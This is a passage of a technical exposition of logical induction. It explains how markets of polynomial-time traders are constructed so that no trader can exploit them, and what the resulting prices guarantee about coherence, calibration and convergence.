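Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", no plausible world matches the last row, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the purchase every day, it exploits the market, even though neither A nor B ever appears among the theorems.

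A trader can exploit a market without being certain to gain. Suppose the price of a sentence that the deductive process never refutes sinks towards zero, and a trader buys one share for at most $0.50, another for at most $0.25, another for at most $0.125, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. At every stage the sentence is true in some plausible world, so the trader's net worth in such worlds also grows without limit. This counts as exploitation even if the sentence is false in other plausible worlds, where the trader has lost everything it spent. The test is therefore stricter than the Dutch book test, which rules out only certain losses.

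A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor by giving an algorithm that constructs it.

### Profits that do not count

A finite profit is not exploitation, however large. A programmer could store the first million digits of pi in a trader, which would then buy one share in a correct statement about each digit. If each share cost $0.10 and paid $1, the trader would make $900,000 and then stop. A logical inductor can lose that money, and its prices can be absurd for any finite number of days.

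Unlimited profit doesn't count as exploitation either if it requires unlimited risk. Suppose the price of some unproved sentence keeps swinging between $0.40 and $0.60. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. The first two rounds earn $22. After the trader pays $400 for the next 1,000 shares, its net worth is −$378 in worlds where the sentence is false. Selling those shares brings its total profit to $222, but it then pays $4,000 for 10,000 more, which makes its worst case −$3,778. Every round makes money, but the potential loss grows without limit, so this trader does not exploit the market. A trader that never held more than one share would exploit it, because it would earn $0.20 a round and never be down more than $0.40.

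Slow proofs create the same risk even when every bet wins. A program might always print 0, 1 or 2 but take so long that the deductive process confirms this for input n only on day 2ⁿ. Suppose the market prices each statement "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" at $0.60. A trader that buys the nth statement on day n has spent $60 by day 100, when only six of its shares are sure to pay, so its worst plausible net worth is −$54. By day 1,000 it is −$591, and it keeps falling.

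A trader can exploit the market even if it waits for each bet to settle before placing the next. One such trader places its first five bets on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth settles on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. It gains $0.40 on every bet and is never down more than $0.60, so it exploits the market. The criterion rules out both slow and fast exploitation, but it sets no deadline for the prices to improve.

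Mathematicians use a similar test to define randomness. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) describes an asset whose price rises or falls by a fixed percentage with each coin toss, and traders whose losses can never exceed a fixed credit, whatever the tosses. An infinite sequence of tosses is "computably random" exactly when the gains of every such computable trader stay bounded along it. The logical induction criterion requires something similar of prices, but only against polynomial-time traders.

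### Why polynomial time?

The choice of polynomial time is mostly one of convenience, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that it is "not crucial to the definition". Polynomial-time procedures are easy to combine. If a program can write the nth sentence of a sequence in polynomial time, it can also write sentence number n² in polynomial time. A result about the price of the nth sentence on day n therefore also covers the price of sentence number n² on day n. A limit of n² steps would break this, because writing sentence number n² could take n⁴ steps.

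With a stricter limit on traders' running time, such as linear time, the logical inductor could run faster but would miss more patterns. A pattern that takes n cubed steps to write down might stay mispriced forever, because no permitted trader could bet on it.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) limits traders much more severely, to bets on at most k logically linked statements. Suppose A and B each cost $0.60 and "A and B" costs $0.10. No two of these prices conflict, so a trader limited to two statements can't make a sure profit. A trader allowed three can sell A and B separately for a total of $1.20 and buy "A and B" for $0.10. It then owes at most $1 on balance, so it gains at least $0.10. For a fixed k, a computer can check for such opportunities in polynomial time. Checking a finite list of prices for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known polynomial-time method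 always works. Dragonevskiy uses these limited traders to test language models, and found sure profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked when he asked them about the same fact in different formats or in negated form.

A broader class of traders, such as exponential-time traders, would place stricter requirements on the prices and take longer to satisfy. But no computable market can resist every computable trader, at least if the deductive process eventually publishes what programs print, as the Peano example does. A program produces the prices, so a trader with unlimited time could run it on day n before placing an order. The trader could look up the price of "this sentence's price on day n is below $0.50", then order one share if the price was below $0.50 and sell one if it wasn't. The rules allow this because an order for a fixed number of shares is continuous. Each trade would gain at least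 $0.50 and risk no more than $0.50, so the trader would exploit the market by waiting for each trade to settle before making the next.

The same argument shows that a logical inductor cannot run in polynomial time, because an efficient trader could then copy it. Svozil proves a similar pair of results for ordinary asset prices. For any computable price sequence that changes at every step, some computable trader profits at every step. Some computable price sequence also exists for each computable trader that gives exact orders, such that the trader loses money on every position it takes.

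## How are prices found that no trader can exploit?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing a program that computes one. In this program, Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, TradingFirm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one, and MarketMaker searches for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing.

### One sentence

Suppose two traders trade shares in a single sentence at price p. The first orders 2(0.8 − p) shares, so it buys below $0.80 and sells above. The second orders 0.2 − p shares. Their combined order is 1.8 − 3p, which is zero at $0.60. At that price the first trader buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells 0.4.

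MarketMaker uses only the combined order to set prices. At $0.60 the two traders' orders cancel, so their combined gain is zero whether the sentence is true or false. Individually, the first trader gains $0.16 if it is true and loses $0.24 if it is false, and the second trader's result is the opposite in each case.

Some combined orders don't reach zero at any price from $0 to $1. Suppose the second trader instead buys one share whatever the price. The combined order is then 2.6 − 2p, which is still 0.6 of a share at $1, so MarketMaker sets the price at $1. Together the two traders pay $0.60, which they get back if the sentence is true and lose if it is false. If a combined order sells at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $0, and the traders receive nothing for shares they may have to pay out on.

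Because orders are continuous, these cases cover every possible order for one sentence. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) had already used this argument for a forecaster who predicts a sequence of bits and a gambler who bets against the forecasts. If the gambler must announce a continuous betting rule before each forecast, the forecaster can ensure that the gambler's capital never grows, whatever the bits are.

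Prices set this way are only as informative as the bets they protect against. One gambler in *Defensive Forecasting* tests whether the forecasts are too low on average by staking a fixed fraction of its capital on a 1 every time. Because this bet doesn't depend on the price, the forecaster keeps the gambler from profiting by forecasting 1 every time, which makes the forecasts useless.

A more discerning gambler looks at past errors. If 1s have come up more often than forecasts near 0.5 implied, it buys at prices near 0.5. The forecaster must then choose a price at which past errors in nearby forecasts cancel out. Vovk and colleagues ran this method on 1,000 random bits, halving the range of candidate prices ten times to find each forecast. The forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which is based on the proportion of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 0s followed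 by 1,000 1s. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the 0s began. When the 1s began, they rose again, with a pause around 0.5.

### Many sentences

With more than one sentence, a trader's order for A may depend on the price of B, so MarketMaker cannot set the prices one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adjusts them all together. For each sentence A that the combined trader might trade,

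new price of A = max(0, min(1, old price of A + shares of A ordered at the old prices)).

The rule adds the number of shares the trader orders to the current price, counting a sale as a negative order. This raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, but the rule keeps every price between 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price makes little economic sense, but the proof only requires a rule that moves prices in the right direction.

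A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The rule maps this cube to itself, and the map is continuous because the orders are continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is.

At a fixed point, the combined trader cannot gain from any sentence. If it buys shares in A, the price of A must be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it. If it sells shares in A, the price must be $0. Buying at $1 and selling at $0 never make money, so the total gain is zero or less in every world. This holds even in worlds that break the rules of logic by making both A and not-A true.

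Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point but gives no method for finding it. In the first example, the rule turns p into 1.8 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1. Repeatedly applying the rule from $0.50 gives $0.80, $0.20, and then $1 and $0 alternating forever, so the price never reaches the fixed point of $0.60.

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Levin with an older proof of the existence result, which takes a different route and covers outcomes more general than bits. For each outcome, there is a set of forecasts at which the gambler does not gain. Any finite number of these sets have a forecast in common, and it follows that all of them do.

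### Searching for the prices

The prices at a fixed point may be irrational, so a program might never finish writing them down. MarketMaker therefore uses an approximation. On day n, it checks finite lists of rational prices one by one and stops at the first that lets the combined trader gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The search always ends. The trader's largest possible gain is zero or less at the fixed point and changes continuously with the prices, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ at all nearby points, including some where every price is rational. Checking each list of prices also takes finite time, because the combined trader deals in finitely many sentences on any day and the program only has to try every way of making those sentences true or false.

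Suppose the combined order is 1.8 − 3p every day and the search tries 0 and 1 first, then fractions with small denominators. On day 1 the limit is $0.50. The search rejects 0 and 1 and accepts 1/2, where the traders would gain $0.15 if the sentence were true. It accepts 1/2 again on day 2, when the limit is $0.25. On day 3 the limit is $0.125, so the search rejects 1/2. It also rejects 2/3, where the traders would gain about $0.13 if the sentence were false, and eventually accepts 3/5.

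The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than $1 over any number of days, so the combined trader's total gain always stays below $1 in every world. The trader therefore does not exploit the market.

### Why the traders need budgets

Limiting the combined gain doesn't stop one trader from making money at another's expense. Suppose A costs a, not-A costs b, and there are three traders. An arbitrageur orders 1 − a − b shares of each sentence, so it sells both when their prices add up to more than $1. A bull orders 0.7 − a shares of A, and a bear orders 0.6 − b shares of not-A. The three orders cancel when A costs $0.60 and not-A costs $0.50.

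| | Shares of A | Shares of not-A | Gain if A is true | Gain if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageur | −0.1 | −0.1 | +$0.01 | +$0.01 |
| Bull | +0.1 | 0 | +$0.04 | −$0.06 |
| Bear | 0 | +0.1 | −$0.05 | +$0.05 |
| Together | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

These prices are incoherent, but they pass MarketMaker's test because the combined trader gains nothing. If the same orders came in every day, MarketMaker could keep posting these prices, and the arbitrageur would exploit the market at the expense of the bull and the bear.

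Now suppose each trader must stop once it has lost $1 in some plausible world, and that A remains undecided. After 16 days the bull has lost $0.96 in the worlds where A is false. On day 17 it can risk only its last $0.04, and then it stops trading. The orders of the arbitrageur and the bear cancel when A costs $0.40 and not-A costs $0.60. These prices add up to $1, so the arbitrageur stops trading too, after earning about $0.17 in total.

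Budgeter enforces such limits. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. If the trader's net worth has ever fallen to −b or lower in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its orders from then on. Otherwise, it divides the day's order by

the largest value, over plausible worlds, of max(1, today's loss / (b + net worth so far)).

b + net worth so far is the money the trader has left in that world. Suppose a trader with a $5 budget is already down $3 in one plausible world, and today's order would lose another $4 there. The trader has $2 left, so Budgeter divides the whole order by 4/2 = 2. The trader could afford the loss in a world where it is $1 ahead, but Budgeter scales the order to the worst case.

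Today's loss depends on prices that MarketMaker has not yet set, so Budgeter writes the division into the trader's formula. The new formula is still permitted because the divisor is never less than 1.

The budgeted copy never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world. It trades exactly like the original until the day the limit takes effect. On that day, the copy can lose only what it has left, and from the next day it orders nothing. If the original never loses as much as b dollars in any plausible world, the two are identical.

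The construction uses the deductive process only to set these limits. MarketMaker checks its prices against all worlds, including logically impossible ones. A new theorem affects prices by ruling out worlds, which changes how much money each trader has left. In the example, if the deductive process had published A on day 10, Budgeter would have stopped counting the bull's losses in worlds where A was false. The bear's losses would have become certain, and the bear would have run out of money if it had kept buying shares in not-A.

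### Adding up all the traders

TradingFirm needs a list that includes every polynomial-time trader. No general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues pair every program with every polynomial that has whole-number coefficients. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't written a valid formula by then, the pair places no orders that day. Every pair is therefore a polynomial-time trader, and the list includes every such trader, paired with a polynomial that gives it enough time.

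Trader number k joins on day k. TradingFirm makes a copy of it for every whole-dollar budget and multiplies the copy's orders by a coefficient that shrinks with both k and b:

combined order = sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k with budget b).

Multiplying a copy's orders by a coefficient multiplies its possible loss by the same coefficient. The copies of trader 1 can therefore lose at most $1 in total, those of trader 2 at most $0.50, those of trader 3 at most $0.25, and so on, so the combined trader can never lose more than $2 in a plausible world.

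Only finitely many traders have joined by any given day, and although each has infinitely many copies, TradingFirm can still write down the sum. From the traders' formulas, it computes an amount that is more than any trader could have lost so far, whatever the prices. All copies of a trader with budgets above that amount place the same order, so TradingFirm adds their coefficients and writes them as one term.

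These coefficients never change, whereas a Kelly bettor's share of the wealth rises and falls with the accuracy of her forecasts. A trader that does well gains influence only by placing larger orders, which its profits let it do within its budget. A trader that does badly loses influence as its copies run out of money, starting with those with the smallest budgets.

### The proof

The complete algorithm repeats two steps each day. TradingFirm takes the prices of all earlier days and the theorems published so far, and writes a formula for the combined order. MarketMaker then finds prices for that formula, and those prices join the history that TradingFirm uses the next day. In symbols, if P_n is the price list for day n,

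P_n = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(P_1, …, P_(n−1)), P_1, …, P_(n−1)).

This avoids circularity because TradingFirm outputs a rule for responding to today's prices, and it can compute that rule before the prices are set.

Suppose an efficient trader exploits these prices. It appears in TradingFirm's list, say as number k. TradingFirm leaves out the trader's trades on the first k − 1 days, but this changes the trader's net worth by at most a fixed amount, so the version that joins on day k also exploits the market.

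By the definition of exploitation, there is a limit to how much this version can be down in any plausible world. If b is a whole number above that limit, Budgeter never has to reduce the orders of the copy with budget b, so that copy exploits the market too.

Let X be that copy's net worth in some plausible world. It contributes X/2^(k+b) to the combined trader's net worth. The other copies together lose at most $2, so

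combined net worth ≥ X/2^(k+b) − 2.

The copy exploits the market, so X can be as large as one likes. The combined trader's net worth would then be unlimited too, but MarketMaker keeps it below $1 in every world. This is a contradiction, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

The same inequality limits what each budgeted copy can earn. Since X/2^(k+b) − 2 must be less than 1, X must be less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a $1 budget, the limit is $12 for the first trader and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth. Every limit is finite, but the proof does not rule out a trader far down the list making an enormous profit before the prices improve.

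### An ensemble without an agreement

The traders never negotiate or agree on a probability. At $0.60, the first trader in the opening example is still buying and the second is still selling. TradingFirm gives every program on its list a coefficient based on the program's position on the list and its budget, then adds up the orders. A human investor who expected to lose could stay out of the market, but a program on the list stays out only if its own formula orders nothing.

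MarketMaker works out how the traders' combined formula would respond to each possible price list, then picks one that leaves them almost no joint profit, so it isn't acting on their behalf either. The prices reflect what the traders can detect only because the combined trader could otherwise profit from it. Unlike the members of Acme's board, who had to follow a procedure they had adopted together, the traders need only respond to the same prices.

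### Other versions

The same approach works for observations instead of mathematical sentences. In *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), a forecaster assigns probabilities to infinite sequences of observations, and gamblers bet against it. A gambler can choose any payoff that varies continuously with the forecast and the sequence. The gambler pays the payoff's expected value under the forecast, so every bet is fair by the forecaster's probabilities. A generalisation of Brouwer's theorem shows that some forecast always prevents the gamblers from making a combined profit, which limits what each can earn.

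Kosoy uses this to make a forecaster learn regularities that cover only part of what happens. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the remaining bits follow no pattern the forecaster knows. A gambler that bets only on the repetitions would profit without limit from a forecaster that kept missing them, so a forecaster that no gambler can exploit must come to treat them as nearly certain, even if the other bits remain unpredictable. Kosoy proves that such a forecaster exists, but the paper does not analyse how long its forecasts would take to compute.

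An online essay, *Bounded Oracle Induction*, keeps the budgets and the combined trader but replaces MarketMaker's search with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The oracle reports whether a program's probability of printing 1 is above a given threshold, even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids the paradoxes of self-reference.

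In this version, the market's prices always form a probability distribution over complete strings of bits, so the market could not price A at $0.60 and not-A at $0.50. In exchange, no trader may risk more than $1 on a single day. The essay conjectures but does not prove that this market would have all the desirable properties of a logical inductor.

### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" but give no figure, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. With 20 sentences, the search for prices alone may require MarketMaker to check more than a million combinations of true and false for each price list it tries. If it considered only ten possible prices for each sentence, there would already be 10²⁰ lists. Vovk and colleagues searched by repeatedly halving the range, but that method needs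 a single price to move up or down.

The second difficulty affects every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs, and a faster computer wouldn't remove it. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence A and every margin ε, a day after which the price of A will stay above 1 − ε.

To see why, suppose such a program existed. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence A was provable by running two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof of A, and the second looks for a margin ε and a day after the program's deadline on which A still costs 1 − ε or less. If A is provable, only the first search succeeds. If A is not provable, its price cannot approach $1, because a trader could then exploit the market by selling shares in A, just as the trader in the previous section did by buying ever cheaper shares in a sentence that was never refuted. The second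 search therefore succeeds. The two searches would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do for a theory such as Peano arithmetic.

Every logical inductor involves some trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how large this trade-off is. They do not intend the algorithm for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor weighs every computable hypothesis and is uncomputable, but practical forecasting methods also combine many predictors and favor the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a similar experiment with logical induction, which they had not tried. It would use a narrow subject, a collection of very fast traders, and a standard approximation method such as gradient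 descent to find nearly stable prices.

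## How coherent is a logical inductor, and how soon?

No program can compute how long a logical inductor will take to recognise each theorem. The logical induction criterion still guarantees a good deal about where prices end up and which patterns they reflect along the way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of these guarantees by describing an efficient trader that could exploit the market if the guarantee failed. The guarantees therefore hold for any algorithm that satisfies the criterion.

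### Prices settle

For every sentence A, the price on day n, P_n(A), converges to a limit P_∞(A) as n grows.

If the price of A instead fell below $0.40 and rose above $0.60 infinitely often, the trader described earlier, which buys a single share low and sells it high, would exploit the market. Because it must respond gradually to prices, it starts buying at $0.45 and holds a full share if the price falls to $0.40. It starts selling at $0.55 and has nothing left once the price reaches $0.60.

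To see that it exploits the market, compare it with a trader that places the same orders but always deals at $0.50. That trader's cash is never below −$0.50, because it never holds more than one share. The real trader does at least $0.05 better on every share it buys or sells, so

cash ≥ 0.05 × (shares bought + shares sold) − 0.50.

Each full swing in the price adds two shares to the total, so the trader's cash grows without limit. Any share it still holds is worth at least $0, so its net worth never falls below −$0.50.

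### The limit is coherent

The limiting prices form a probability distribution over all the complete and consistent ways of settling every sentence. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough for this:

- If the theory proves A, then P_∞(A) = 1.
- If the theory refutes A, then P_∞(A) = 0.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then P_∞(A or B) = P_∞(A) + P_∞(B).

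Suppose the price of a theorem settled at $0.90. A trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining about $0.10 on each. If the price of a refuted sentence settled at $0.10, a trader could sell a share every day for the same gain. For the third condition, a trader repeats the bookie's trick with "A or B" every day. If A and B settle at $0.30 and $0.40 while "A or B" settles at $0.60, the trader keeps $0.10 a day.

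These traders must wait to trade until the proof has appeared and prices are close to their limits, and no general method can tell when that is. The theorem's proof handles this by writing the starting date into the trader's program. Some date is late enough, so an efficient trader with that date exists, even if nobody can say which date it is. This is one reason the theorem gives no timetable.

Good behaviour in the limit is easy to achieve. A program that priced every sentence at $0 and raised each theorem to $1 when its proof appeared would meet the first two conditions without predicting anything. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already had a fully coherent limit. Logical induction adds accuracy before the proofs appear.

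### Theorems before their proofs

If a program can list theorems A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on in polynomial time, then P_n(A_n) approaches 1. If the program lists refutable sentences instead, P_n(A_n) approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction.

If P_n(A_n) kept falling below $0.95, a trader that waited for each bet to settle before placing the next would gain more than $0.05 each time and exploit the market. Checking whether a bet has settled may take longer than the trader's time limit allows, so on day n it runs each check for at most n steps and treats the bet as open until some check finishes. It may detect a settlement late, but this only delays its profits.

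In the earlier example of a slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, the day-n price of the statement about input n therefore approaches $1 as n grows, although the proof appears only on day 2ⁿ. For the hundredth input, that is about day 1.3 × 10³⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their version, Hardy checks enough of the formulas to start trusting new ones that he is far from able to prove.

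Prices also stay near the right level once they reach it. For sentences far enough down the list, the price is close to $1 on day n and every later day.

### Constraints between sentences

For each n, exactly one of the statements "on input n, the program prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" is true, and the sum of their prices on day n approaches $1. Provability induction does not cover these statements because they are not all theorems. If the sum kept rising to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each, wait until the theory established that exactly one would pay, and keep $0.10. If the sum kept falling to $0.90, the trader could buy one share of each.

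The same holds for any linear equation or inequality between truth values, as long as a program can list the instances efficiently and the coefficients stay within a fixed bound. If exactly three of the seven sentences in each group are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3. If one sentence always implies another, its price eventually exceeds the other's by no more than a shrinking error.

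This is the closest the criterion comes to day-by-day coherence. It concerns only how prices relate to each other, so the three sentences with the highest prices in a group of seven may all be false.

### Frequencies and calibration

When the market can't predict individual answers, its prices approach the fraction of sentences that are true. Suppose sentence n is the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody could calculate the digit by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, without proof, that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite sublist in which 7s make up more or less than a tenth of the digits. On that assumption, the price of sentence n on day n approaches $0.10.

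If the price repeatedly fell to $0.07, a trader could buy at that price while limiting its unsettled bets to one share. A hundred shares would cost $7, and about ten would pay $1 each. The trader's purchases are a sublist picked out by an efficient rule, so by assumption a tenth of them pay in the long run. Provability induction is the special case in which the frequency is 1.

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the sentences she prices at $0.80 are true. Suppose a logical inductor prices a list of sentences, one each day, that the theory will eventually prove or refute. If it prices infinitely many of them between $0.79 and $0.81, and the fraction of those that are true converges, it converges to between 79% and 81%. If it converged to 90%, a trader could buy a little of each and gain about $0.10 a share on average, while keeping its outstanding bets within a fixed limit.

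A forecaster can easily fake calibration by underpricing sentences she knows are true. Suppose she prices 100 sentences at $0.80 and only 70 are true. If she adds 50 that she knows are true and prices them at $0.80 too, then 120 of the 150 are true, which is 80%. A stronger theorem rules out this trick when an efficient rule can tell the added sentences from the original ones. On any infinite sublist that such a rule picks out, if the average gap between price and truth converges, it converges to zero.

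It may not settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether some unpredictable digit of pi is even. A price of $0.50 is reasonable for every sentence. If the clusters happen to alternate between true and false, the record looks like this:

| Size of cluster | Answer | Fraction true so far |
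|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 100% |
| 10 | False | 9% |
| 100 | True | 91% |
| 1,000 | False | 9% |
| 10,000 | True | 91% |

The fraction passes through 50% during every cluster after the first, and the theorem guarantees only that the average gap keeps returning to zero. The average gap is guaranteed to converge to zero on sublists so sparse that an efficient program can find out each answer before the market has to price the next sentence.

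### Sentences that no proof settles

If the theory can neither prove nor refute A, then P_∞(A) lies strictly between 0 and 1, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. A trader that keeps buying shares in A as their price falls, spending no more than $1 in total, prevents the price from approaching zero. A trader that sells in the same way prevents it from approaching $1.

The limiting prices must also allow a nonzero probability for theories with infinitely many axioms, such as the standard axioms of set theory. If the market treated each axiom as an independent coin toss, the first 20 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of all being true, and the chance for the whole theory would be zero. In a logical inductor, the limiting price of "the first n axioms are all true" stays above some fixed positive amount for every n, as long as a program can list the axioms and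 they are consistent with the market's theory.

For a single sentence A that the theory does not refute, the limiting price has a floor:

P_∞(A) ≥ C × 2^(−k),

where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints A, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. Ten extra bits lower this floor by a factor of 1,024.

These results concern only the limit. On any given day, the market may price an unsettled sentence at $0 or $1, but that price can change later, unlike a zero probability under Bayes' rule.

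### Trust in later prices

Under Bayes' rule, a person's probability for A today equals the probability she expects, on average, to give it tomorrow. A logical inductor comes to satisfy a similar condition, although computation as well as evidence changes its prices.

Suppose A costs $0.60 today, and the market's expected price for A on some later day is $0.70. A trader can bet on that later price by buying or selling a bundle containing a hundredth of a share in each of 100 sentences: "the price of A that day will be above $0.00", "above $0.01" and so on up to "above $0.99". The bundle pays the later price of A, rounded up to the nearest cent.

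The trader sells the bundle for $0.70 and buys a share in A for $0.60. On the later day it sells the share at the current price, which covers what it owes on the bundle to within a cent, so it gains at least $0.09 whether the price of A has risen or fallen. So for an efficient list of sentences, the gap between the price of the nth sentence on day n and its expected later price shrinks to zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger property they call self-trust. Roughly, today's price for A, conditional on its later price being above $0.95, is at least about $0.95, even if A seems unlikely now.

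The exact self-trust theorem uses a gradual threshold to handle sentences about their own prices. One example is "this sentence's price on day 1,000 will be below $0.50". If the price that day is exactly $0.50, the sentence is false, so its price conditional on that fact should be near zero. A logical inductor learns this for lists of such sentences. With the gradual threshold, the condition is only that the later price is extremely close to $0.50, and today's conditional price is about $0.50.

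### What can go wrong on one day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the logical induction criterion. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to $0, because a finite profit is not exploitation.

They also give an example in which the market's prices don't yet reflect that "A and B" implies B. On day 17, "A and B" costs $0.12 and B costs $0.01. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the first price by the second, which gives A a probability of 1,200% given B, though their definition caps it at 100%. A trader could sell a share in "A and B" and buy one in B. If "A and B" is true, B is also true, and the share in B pays what the trader owes, so the trader gains at least $0.11. With a million shares of each, the gain is at least $110,000. The prices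 that day are therefore incoherent by de Finetti's standard.

The guarantees about lists do not rule this out. P_n(A_n) approaches 1 if, for every margin ε, there is a day N after which P_n(A_n) is always above 1 − ε, but N can be arbitrarily large. Inserting a single theorem at the tenth or millionth place in a list doesn't affect whether the prices converge, so the guarantees do not constrain that theorem's price on that day.

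Provability induction also requires that a program be able to list the sentences efficiently. The true statements about unpredictable digits of pi are all theorems, but separating them from the false ones would require calculating the digits. Provability induction therefore doesn't apply to them, and their prices may stay at $0.10 until the proofs can be found.

### Counting errors without dating them

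The algorithm made from MarketMaker and TradingFirm limits the number of times a price can swing. Suppose the trader that profits from swings between $0.40 and $0.60 is hundredth on the algorithm's list and starts trading with no shares on the day it joins. It always risks less than $1, so the inequality in the existence proof limits its profit to about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. Each swing earns it at least $0.10, so the price can make at most about 7.6 × 10³¹ full swings after the trader joins.

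The limit is finite, and anyone who knows the order of the list can calculate it. But it doesn't determine when the last swing happens, because the price may stay still for any length of time between swings. No computable function can give the date of the last swing for every provable sentence.

Garrabrant and colleagues stress instead that a logical inductor learns to predict theorems before they are proved. If the proof of the nth theorem appears on day f(n), the market learns to price that theorem correctly f(n) − n days early, and f may grow as fast as one likes. This is a good reply to the complaint that the market merely waits for proofs, but it leaves largely open when the advantage begins.

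Suppose the proof of the nth theorem appears on day 2ⁿ, and the market reliably prices that theorem above $0.95 on day n only when n is at least a million. The market then prices the millionth theorem correctly on day 1,000,000, long before its proof appears on day 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the guarantee does not ensure that the market prices the 20th theorem correctly on day 20, or even on day 1,000, and the proof of that theorem does not appear until day 1,048,576.

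Counting in days can also make the market look faster than it is. Computing the prices for day n may take much longer than running the slow program on input n, in which case anyone with the same computer could have run the program instead. The market's lead saves computation only if the difficulty of the proofs grows faster than the market's running time. The theorem does cover lists where this happens, because it puts no limit on f. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well their algorithm meets standards that it satisfies only in the limit.

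### Universal claims

Let C be the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which means that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction, of any length. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove C, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If everything it proves about whole numbers is true, it cannot refute C either. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic therefore gives C a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

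The market does come to assign high prices to every finite part of C. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n grows. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, a program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well on this test. But given any efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor comes to assign low prices to their consistency even when the shortest contradictions are very long, while the simpler program would treat each theory as consistent until a contradiction was found.

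No trader can push the price of C itself to $1. After any number of days, C is still false in some plausible world, so a trader that kept buying shares at $0.60 would face possible losses that grew without limit, and no proof would ever settle its bets.

This may seem too cautious, since one might expect a reasoner who checks more and more instances of a universal claim, all of them true, to become certain of the claim in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call this requirement Gaifman inductivity, after the 1964 work by Gaifman that inspired it. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, constructs a probability distribution that satisfies a condition from Gaifman, which ties the probability of a universal sentence to the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts. But no computable sequence of prices can approximate that distribution.

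Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that the requirement has a serious drawback. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) describes the result. Suppose a computable method becomes certain of every true sentence of the form "for every x, …", where a program can check each instance. If the method also meets some modest coherence conditions, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that …".

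A sentence about its own price shows how the conflict arises. Let S be the sentence "for every m, S costs less than 1/m dollars on some day after day m".

1. Suppose S is false. Then for some particular m, S costs at least 1/m dollars on every day after day m.
2. That fact is a true universal claim, and a program can check each instance by computing the price for that day. The method therefore becomes certain of it.
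3. The fact implies that S is false. If the limit is coherent, the price of S must approach zero.
4. But S always costs at least 1/m dollars after day m, so its price cannot approach zero. S must therefore be true.
5. Since S is true, its price falls below 1/m dollars after day m for every m. If the price converges, it converges to zero.

The method ends up certain that a true sentence is false. A logical inductor avoids this by staying uncertain about some true universal claims. Every computable method with a coherent limit must do one or the other, and staying uncertain seems better because it leaves room to add assumptions later. Someone willing to assume C can use the market's conditional prices given C, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these form a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic with C added as an axiom.

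### Proofs in a misleading order

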